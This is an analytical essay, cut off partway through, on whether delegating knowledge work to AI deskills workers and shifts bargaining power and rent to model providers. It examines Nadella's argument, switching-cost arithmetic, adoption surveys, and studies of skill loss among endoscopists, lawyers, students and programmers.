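# How outsourcing cognitive work to AI could shift expertise and economic power to the firms that run the models

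## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A small number of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run the large AI models that companies now use for help with writing, programming, research and analysis. Delegation here means that a customer firm pays a provider for access and gives the model tasks, or parts of tasks, that an employee would otherwise do.

Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and others have argued that delegation on a large scale could do more than save time. Expertise would drain from the firms and workers who delegate, and bargaining power would follow it to the model providers. In full, the argument strings together five claims:

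1. Firms and workers delegate a large share of their knowledge work to AI systems.
2. The people who delegate lose skill at the work, or never acquire it (deskilling).
3. Their know-how passes into models that the providers own, by way of usage data: the prompts, corrections and records of work that customers produce as they go.
4. Customer firms cannot easily leave, either for another provider or by taking the work back.
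5. The providers keep an outsized share of the gains.

Any of these can be true without the next being true. An accountant can delegate work to AI for years and keep her skills by reworking a sample of the figures herself. A firm's lawyers can forget how to draft a contract without any provider learning from them, if the firm runs an open-weight model (one whose maker has published its trained parameters) on its own machines. A provider can learn a great deal from a customer and still lose that customer to a rival that learned the same things elsewhere. And a provider whose customers can't easily leave can still make little money if most of its revenue goes to chips and electricity.

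The whole argument is therefore much less certain than its individual claims. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the full chain about a 33% chance. If one claim is false, the others may well still describe a problem, but it will be a different one. A provider that overcharges captive customers whose staff have lost no skill is an ordinary monopoly problem. If workers lose skill while AI gets cheaper every year, the concern is education and resilience, since providers gain no particular power from the loss.

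### Tacit knowledge, outside options, switching costs and rent

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use without having written it down. An insurance adjuster may see from the way a garage itemises its estimate that the garage has padded the bill, without being able to explain how she can tell. A competitor who stole the office manual would not get this skill. But each time the adjuster corrects an AI system's draft, she records a judgment she has never put into words, and someone with enough of these records could train a model to imitate her. This is why tacit knowledge matters so much to the claim about know-how passing into models.

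The remaining terms concern price. In a hypothetical case, a law firm pays a provider to review contracts. Serving the firm costs the provider $60,000 a year, including a normal return for its investors. A rival offers equally good reviews for $70,000. This offer is the law firm's outside option, meaning its best alternative if talks with its current provider fail.

Switching providers also costs money, because staff would have to rewrite the firm's templates, test the new model on old contracts and put up with some faulty reviews in the meantime. Suppose this switching cost is $90,000, or $30,000 a year over a three-year contract. The firm gains nothing by leaving until its present provider charges more than $100,000 a year, which is the rival's price plus the yearly switching cost. At that price, $40,000 of what the provider collects is economic rent, the income above what it would need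 to stay in the business.

If *c* is the provider's cost of serving the customer, *a* the yearly price of the best alternative and *s* the switching cost per year, then the price can rise to *a* + *s*, and the rent can reach *a* + *s* − *c*. The provider may get less, depending on how the two sides bargain. A fall in *a* or *s* lowers this maximum. On switching costs, Javaid Sofi argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that a provider will struggle to charge a premium if buyers can cheaply replace its model. He adds that models behave differently and use different formats, so even a well-prepared customer may have to test and rebuild before it can move.

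Now suppose the law firm's own staff lose the skill. Reviewing the contracts in-house would then cost $250,000 a year instead of $160,000, because the firm would have to hire and train people from scratch (both figures include the cost of the move). While the rival is in the market, the price ceiling stays at $100,000, because the rival is still the firm's best alternative. If the rival closes, the ceiling rises to $250,000, whereas it would have risen only to $160,000 if the staff had kept their skill.

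Deskilling makes a customer dependent on AI in general. Whether this harms the customer depends on how many providers compete and how cheaply the customer can switch between them. People who expect competition to defeat the argument assume that a rival provider will always be available. Proponents of the argument expect the rival's offer to be worse, or switching to be more expensive, than it looks from outside.

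### Nadella's version

The most widely read statement of the argument comes from Nadella, who first made it in conversation. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Laurence Fink of the asset manager BlackRock asked him whether people misunderstand data sovereignty. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), Nadella replied that sovereignty depends on whether a firm can embed its tacit knowledge in the weights of a model it controls (weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves). He called the location of the data centre the least important part. A firm that cannot embed its knowledge this way, he said, is "leaking enterprise value to some model company somewhere." He expected this to become the year's most discussed question about sovereignty.

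Nadella presented the loss as true by definition, but a firm that keeps its know-how in its employees' heads and buys AI for routine work does not lose anything just because it owns no model. His conclusion holds only if working with a provider's model transfers the firm's know-how to the provider. He gave no example of a firm where this had happened.

Nadella published the longer version on 14 June 2026, in an essay titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". It appeared on his personal blog and on X, where it drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. The "frontier" is the most capable AI of the day. Nadella wants "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model" (The Tribune, *Building a frontier ecosystem over models essential for global economic value*), by which he means an economy in which every industry and every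 country gets some of the value.

A blog reposted much of the essay as *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). Nadella divides a firm's knowledge into human capital, the knowledge, judgment and relationships of its people, and "token capital", the AI capability that the firm builds and owns. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models process.) He warns that models can keep absorbing the expertise of people and organisations and turn it into a commodity. His test of whether a firm is safe is whether it can replace the general-purpose model it uses without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up around that model.

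Nadella compares this to offshoring. In the first phase of globalisation, he writes, outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies while the GDP figures looked fine. He fears a repeat in which the returns go to a few AI systems and "entire industries find their knowledge commoditized right out from underneath them". He doubts that this would be politically acceptable. The parallel is looser than he suggests, because he describes offshoring as harming the industrial economies that lost the work, whereas with AI the firms that outsource the work are supposed to lose.

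Nadella's version leaves out one of the five claims, that people are losing their skills. He argues that human capital becomes more valuable as token capital grows, and at Davos he called AI a "cognitive amplifier" for knowledge workers. He does caution firms that they can offload a task, or even a job, but never their learning. But his case rests on know-how leaving the firm, on firms being unable to change models without losing it, and on who collects the returns, so support for the deskilling claim has to come from other sources.

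Nadella also runs a company that sells the alternative. A firm that wanted to build its own token capital would need computing power and somewhere to store and process its data, and Microsoft rents out both through Azure, its cloud business. Azure took in more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, Sofi notes, and it earns money whichever model the customer picks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella described Microsoft's opportunity in similar terms, as being "a trusted purveyor of a platform". His view of the models has also changed. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems*, he said in March 2025 that they were "getting commoditized", which would usually prevent their makers from collecting large rents.

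Nadella's interests are mixed, because Microsoft would also share in the gains if a few models did take everything. After OpenAI reorganised its ownership in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. These interests don't make his warning false, but they make his word poor evidence for it, and repeating it doesn't make it stronger evidence. He made the case again in a Wall Street Journal interview a week later, according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*.

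### Lost jobs and lost control

People easily confuse this argument with a simpler one, that AI will take jobs. Goldman Sachs, for example, estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank's economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. So far the effect is small. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies themselves attributed to AI, though that count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). When the US Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

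Flat employment does not refute the argument about expertise, because a firm can keep every employee and still end up unable to do its work without a provider. Conversely, if cheap open-weight models replaced half of an occupation, the workers would lose badly but no provider would collect much rent. The two arguments overlap when a firm dismisses the people who knew how to do a job, because it then worsens its own outside option, by the same arithmetic as in the law firm's case.

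*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger argument, about humanity's hold on its own institutions. Economies, states and cultures, it argues, serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. Once AI supplies the labour and thought, the systems may drift away from what people want. For instance, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could become irreversible and could even end in human extinction. They also distinguish the usual worry, that AI concentrates power in a small group of people, from the possibility that power passes to AI systems themselves, which they ask readers to take seriously. The outsourcing argument is only about power among people, since the companies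 that gain have owners. It also depends less on future progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues', identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, whereas people could become dependent on a provider with models no better than today's. But one mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies directly to outsourcing. In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so human skill can decline before AI does any of the work.

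### How much work people delegate today

In December 2026, Lichtenberg reported that 25.0% of American establishments use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, and that the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The survey also has a figure of 28.2% for use within six months, which is probably a forecast of all users and so implies a rise of about three points. Lichtenberg instead writes that "another" 28.2% expect to use AI by then, which would mean the share doubles by the summer. But his article also says that actual adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. That puts the earlier prediction at 22.7%, which only makes sense as a forecast of all users.

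According to Tabarrok, only 3.7% of businesses said they used AI in September 2023, and about 10% did by late 2025. The Census Bureau then changed its question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. About eight points of the apparent rise to 25.0% therefore come from the change in wording.

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Both sets of figures can be right. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a large office as one establishment each, and large workplaces are adopting AI faster, with more than half of those with over 250 employees expecting to use it within six months. Some employees also use tools their employer has never formally adopted. Andy Kemp's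 *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 47% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, and one in five did not know whether it had.

None of these shares measures how much work people hand over to AI. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a US survey series, comes closer. In May 2026, it found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, but the time they spent using it made up only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Hours of use can still understate how much work people delegate. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then works alone all afternoon may have delegated a day's work.

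AI use is also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults from the summer of 2026. 55% of workers did not use AI regularly, while 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week. That 9% accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

The claim that firms delegate a large share of their knowledge work to AI therefore holds for some occupations and some people, but not yet for the workforce as a whole. Most employees probably use AI too seldom for it to have changed their abilities. If delegation weakens skill, the damage should appear first among heavy users, many of whom are senior people who learned their trade before these tools existed. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent users report spending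 less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. That is mildly reassuring, but how hard people feel they are thinking is a weak guide to how well they would manage without the tool.

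## What delegating work to AI does to a person's own skill

Delegating work to AI can leave people less able to do it themselves. Experts can lose skills they stop using, and learners can fail to build those skills because the AI does the work they would have learned from.

The older worry is that people lose skills they stop using. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system (without AI) for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* People can usually recover a skill faster than a beginner can learn it, so a firm whose accountants are out of practice may be able to manage without the system after a few difficult months. A firm whose accountants had only ever used the system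 would have to train them from scratch.

### Good work with AI is no proof of skill

A manager who looks at an employee's AI-assisted work can't tell whether either process is under way. Psychologists separate performance, meaning how well someone does a task during practice, from learning, which is the change that remains after a delay and in new conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the immediate output as *Y*, and a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of AI use as *K*₀ and *K*₁. What the person has learned is then

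Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

A person's output, *Y*, doesn't show how their skill has changed, because the tool may have done all the work on a good essay or a working program. Measuring the change in skill, Δ*K*, requires testing the person without the tool.

People who have to recall a formula or find their own mistakes tend to remember the material longer than people whose practice goes smoothly. Psychologists call such obstacles desirable difficulties. If they are right, the struggle is part of how a skill forms, and a tool that removes it can improve the work while weakening the learning. Not every difficulty helps, though. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of AI feedback. Direct instructions about what to fix roughly tripled the odds that a student would revise, compared with bare prompts to reflect, which many novices could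 not act on.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how much assisted results can overstate a person's own skill. They had 124 adults put six objects in order using logical clues. In the middle phase, some participants could give up a fraction of a point for a hint from a simulated AI, which revealed where one object belonged. Wu and colleagues used each person's speed in that phase to predict their speed in the last phase, when nobody had help. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had asked for hints, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. Participants placed between three and four objects a minute in the last phase, so those who had asked for hints were about a tenth slower than others who had worked at the same speed in the middle phase.

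AI-assisted work can also mislead employers about the skill of whole groups. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI. An employer who saw only the assisted work might have concluded that the less educated group had caught up in skill.

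### Experts: the colonoscopy studies

Most claims that AI makes experts worse trace back to one study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each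 performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The trial randomised days only after the tool had arrived, so the relevant comparison is a simple before-and-after one, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed capacity for the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for referral is unknown for more than a third of them. The doctors may also have been more hurried, but nobody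 can check because Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor inspects the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, names the mix of patients as a major concern and the missing withdrawal times as another important gap. Zhou adds that the detection rate was low throughout, at 25.7% overall against an American target of 35%, so the result may not carry over to better-performing clinics.

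Chance could also account for some of the fall, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, and a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes.

In the paper's supplementary analysis, doctors using the tool in the months after it arrived found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found without help before then. This difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, either the tool did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the fall in the unassisted detection rate has nothing to do with skill. Budzyń and colleagues favor an explanation closer to the first. They suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits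 of AI because exposure to it had already made doctors worse in the unassisted examinations used for comparison.

The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This is a drop of a fifth, about the same proportion as in the detection rate, though the study was too small to establish it. The drop weakens a popular objection, reported by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the result is hard to square with real skill loss because other measures did not decline significantly. The number of advanced adenomas did stay the same, but these are usually larger and harder to miss.

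It is still odd that people with decades of practice would lose a skill within three months, after an average of about 39 AI-assisted examinations each (not counting the first 100 at each centre, which the analysis left out). Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image while a detection tool was running. If they are right, the doctors still know what an adenoma looks like but have got out of the habit of searching for it, and that habit can come back.

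A Norwegian trial found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement among endoscopists who used AI and then gave it up. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was no different from their starting rate after adjustment for the patients.

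The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. If so, a hospital could give up the tool and return to its old detection rate, so this loss would not make it dependent on the supplier.

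The Norwegian result is uncertain, however. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. The tool didn't measurably help these doctors while they had it, and if they mostly ignored it, it was unlikely to change their habits. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By then the group had also had an average of 17 more months of practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. A retrospective study of only six endoscopists points towards a benefit for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with such a tool did better in their later independent work than those who had trained without one.

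### Call-centre agents and patent lawyers

Outside medicine, there is some evidence that people gain skill from using AI tools. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they kept part of their gains. The assistant had raised productivity most among novices and less skilled agents, and a likely explanation is that people who see hundreds of good replies begin to write similar ones. However, speed is a narrow measure of skill, and a short customer-service reply is easier to learn from at a glance than a 40-page contract.

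Drafting patent applications is closer to the work that the outsourcing argument is about. David Autor and colleagues ran a three-month randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms, according to The Signal's newsletter *Human Advancement* (2026). The lawyers drafted sections of patents and criticised existing drafts, with and without AI, in two rounds three months apart, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Outside raters scored the results blind. With AI, the quality of the work rose by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), and junior lawyers gained the most.

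In the later task without AI, only the senior lawyers beat the control group, by 0.45 standard deviations, which is enough to move an average lawyer above about two-thirds of that group. Three months with the tool had evidently not weakened their skills. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them produced poor work, and more produced good work, than in the control group. Yao reports that Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

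There is little evidence that experts suffer a lasting loss of skill. One contested study found a decline during a period of AI use, one trial found none afterward, and the senior lawyers improved. But even the longest of these exposures to AI was much shorter than the decade Rinta-Kahila's accountants spent with their software, so slow decay remains possible.

### Learners: when the tool does the practice

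The evidence on learners is stronger, because several experiments have assigned AI to some people at random and later tested everyone without it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how using AI for mathematics practice affected about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Fan reports that students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints and withhold solutions. They did 127% better in practice, with no detectable deficit in the exam. This result is often treated as good news, since the hints seem to have prevented the harm. But the students' large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam, so AI improved their performance without a matching improvement in learning.

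Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI provider Anthropic, asked 52 professional software engineers to complete a task with a programming library new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. The assistant did not make the engineers significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used it scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Scientific American. The difference is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score, though Fan describes it as 17% lower. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill an engineer needs to supervise an AI that writes it.

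*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, in which AI use harmed people's persistence and unaided performance after about 15 minutes. In the first, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI version solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

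This comparison had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, with 667 participants, they screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI again did worse once it was gone. Fan summarises the harm across the trials as about 0.42 standard deviations, but it was 0.20 in the better-controlled second experiment.

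Participants had learned fractions at school and were unlikely to forget them in 15 minutes, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The likelier explanations are that the AI users had missed a warm-up or had become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues emphasize the second explanation. They argue that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, and that persistence matters because people need it to acquire any skill. The experiment shows the first step of this process over a few minutes, but leaves open whether months of AI use make people give up sooner in general.

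Other learners have gained from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. The control group averaged 56.3%, and the students who had been given access to AI scored 6.7 points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they wrote that week without AI were also somewhat better in style and relevance. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke compared 334 students who prepared for an economics exam with or without a GPT-4 tutor and found a similar gain of 0.23 standard deviations, according to 190researchblog.

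AI hurt students' learning in Turkey and helped it in Vermont because the students delegated different work. In Vermont, Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent 12% less of their time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information. The AI took over the drafting, but the test measured knowledge of the topic, which the students could still learn. In the Turkish experiment, students who asked for solutions were delegating the work the exam would test. The same difference applies to jobs. An analyst who has AI format her slides may learn more about the market she is studying, but her formatting won't improve.

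The gains may not last in every setting. Fan also cites Barcaui (2025), who gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied. Those who used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower than those who studied in the traditional way.

Experiments this short can't follow anyone for years, so Yao used records of 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for a pattern it would leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the pattern had no significant link to slower progress.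 Among recent entrants to the biggest university contest, teams whose members had shifted further towards the pattern tended to score higher.

Yao interprets this as the qualifying rounds selecting for people who use AI to help them practise, rather than those who have it do the practice for them. This fits the data, but a careful programmer can also produce a clean first attempt, and the shift in practice style doesn't closely match the timing of either GitHub Copilot's or ChatGPT's release. Codeforces' own contests are also unproctored, so some users may have had AI help in the contests that set their ratings, which would make any loss of skill look smaller than it is.

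### Who does the thinking

The results for learners range from clear losses to clear gains, and they tend to follow how much of the thinking the person did. In the second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants reported how they had used the AI:

| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
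| Used AI for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse than the control group. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in screen recordings. Engineers who asked for explanations learned the library, while those who delegated the coding did not. Contractor and Reyes sorted their AI users by their chat logs. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains in test scores after a week. Those who asked for text wrote better essays with AI but lost all of that improvement without it.

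But participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it (the last row of the table) had practically the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The AI can't have caused that difference, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had shown no significant differences on a pretest of three easy problems. The same may be true of people who asked for hints, so some of the apparent damage from asking for answers may reflect lower ability or motivation among the people who asked for them.

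Fan distinguishes the kind of assistance people receive from how much of the thinking they do themselves. An experimenter can assign the tool and its settings, such as a chatbot that gives hints, but can't assign how much mental work a person then does. One student may copy a hint without thinking, while another may check every line of a full solution. By Fan's count, three experiments have randomised the kind of assistance and none has randomised who does the thinking. The Turkish trial is one of the three. In another, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and guided them, and the participants improved by almost a full standard deviation. They may have improved because they did the practising themselves, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

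In their puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly varied how many points they deducted for each hint. People with the low deduction asked for about twice as many hints as people with the high one (6.67 against 3.33 on average). Between the first and last phases, speed rose by 1.95 correct objects a minute in the group without AI, by 1.66 in the high-deduction group and by 1.32 in the low-deduction group. One would expect this order if help displaces practice. However, the difference between the group without AI and the low-deduction group passes only a lenient statistical test, and the groups ended up equally accurate. The best predictor of improvement was the share of time that people spent on a puzzle before asking for help, which was again their own choice.

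Several lines of evidence support the idea that thinking for oneself preserves learning, and the idea fits what psychologists knew about practice before AI. The evidence is still correlational. The idea matters for the outsourcing argument because, if it is true, deskilling depends more on habits and tool settings, which firms can influence, than on AI itself.

### No measurements of the whole workforce

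Fan also concludes that the evidence supports no claim, in either direction, about how AI is affecting the skills of a whole population. AI providers' logs cover millions of conversations, but they record only what people asked for and what they got, not how well the same people do without the tool. In the most common kind of exchange in Anthropic's logs, about a third of the total, the user simply hands over a task and takes the result. Some of these users are experts who could easily have done the task themselves, and others are beginners who missed a chance to learn. Experiments can distinguish the two groups, but they rarely have more than about a thousand participants, most of them students or other novices.

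Larger studies have started to appear in education. Fan describes a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, where students spent less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT was released. Their results rose in unsupervised work and fell in supervised tests. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026), AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut the time they spent on assignments by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The sample is far larger than in any of the experiments, and the effect is at least as large as the one in Turkey.

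These figures are a poor guide to the effects in offices. Homework exists only to build skill, so a pupil who delegates it loses its whole benefit. Employees are there to produce something, and much of what they delegate is work they have already mastered or will never need to master. But gaps in skill are easier to miss at work, because few employers test their staff without AI tools, while school exams eventually reveal what a pupil can't do.

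### The calculator objection

Many people aren't worried by this. Few adults are quick at long division, and it does them no harm because they always have a calculator. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter what people can do without AI if AI is always available.

The calculator is an even better precedent for optimists than this suggests. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills in calculation and problem solving. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment (though cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using technology). They think generative AI might be different because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas AI can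 also do the composing. They call this a hypothesis with limited support so far.

Suppose people do lose skill when they delegate work. With a calculator, the loss is harmless because the device is almost always right, works anywhere and costs nothing after purchase. An AI model that a firm rents from a provider has none of these properties.

Someone has to notice the model's mistakes. In a study that Yao cites, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) found that wrong advice from an AI led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice at all, among experienced radiologists as well as novices. Expertise doesn't guarantee that a person will catch an error, but without it they have little to check the answer against. Better models won't necessarily solve this, because users have very little reason to stay alert for an error that occurs once in a thousand cases. When Dell'Acqua (2022) gave recruiters a high-quality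 AI tool, they disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

The harm an outage does depends on how long it lasts and what the work is. A call centre can cope with running a little slower for an afternoon, but a hospital has a more serious problem if the Polish finding is right and its doctors overlook growths whenever the software is down.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) found that consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem outside its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and might well handle that problem. But people will still have to do whatever the best model can't, which will tend to be the hardest work in the field. Yao is concerned because people learn to do such work by practising on easier problems first, and AI now solves those for them.

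Yao's reply to the objection covers errors, hard tasks and the absence of the tool, but not the supplier. Even if a model made no mistakes, never went down and could handle every task a firm has, lost skill would still cost the firm money, because it would worsen the firm's outside option. Like the law firm in the earlier example, it could face a higher price if no rival provider were left. A pocket calculator doesn't create this problem, because its owner never has to renegotiate with the maker. Progress in AI makes errors and impossible tasks rarer, but it doesn't fix the firm's weaker bargaining position and could make it worse, since people get less practice as the tool improves. The firm needs only enough skilled employees to make a threat to leave believable, but those employees must have learned the work somewhere.

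## How AI changes the training and hiring of beginners

AI now does much of the routine work that beginners learn from. Most experts learned their trade by doing such work in a junior job, for people who already knew the trade. A lawyer, for example, reviews contracts for years before clients want her advice. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call such tasks the curriculum through which workers become skilled. In interviews for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior software engineers said they had become skilled through a long series of menial tasks that nobody had planned as training.

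### What beginners pay for training

A junior job is partly a trade in which the beginner accepts less pay than her work is worth in exchange for know-how. This trade is very old. Beane, in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, imagines a sculptor's apprentice in ancient Athens who hauls marble and cleans up all day while watching the others carve.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills its staff could use elsewhere, because a rival can hire them once they are trained. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano explains that firms can still afford to train juniors because juniors earn back the cost as they learn. For example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, so it has recovered its money before she is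 worth poaching.

Suppose an accounting firm pays a trainee $70,000 a year, and teaching her takes $30,000 of senior colleagues' time. Clients pay $110,000 for the routine work she does. The firm makes $10,000 a year on her, so it comes out ahead even if she leaves when her training ends after three years. Then an AI system becomes available that does the same work for $20,000. Rival firms use it and cut their prices, so clients will pay only $20,000 for her work. Employing her would now lose the firm $80,000 a year, or $240,000 over the three years.

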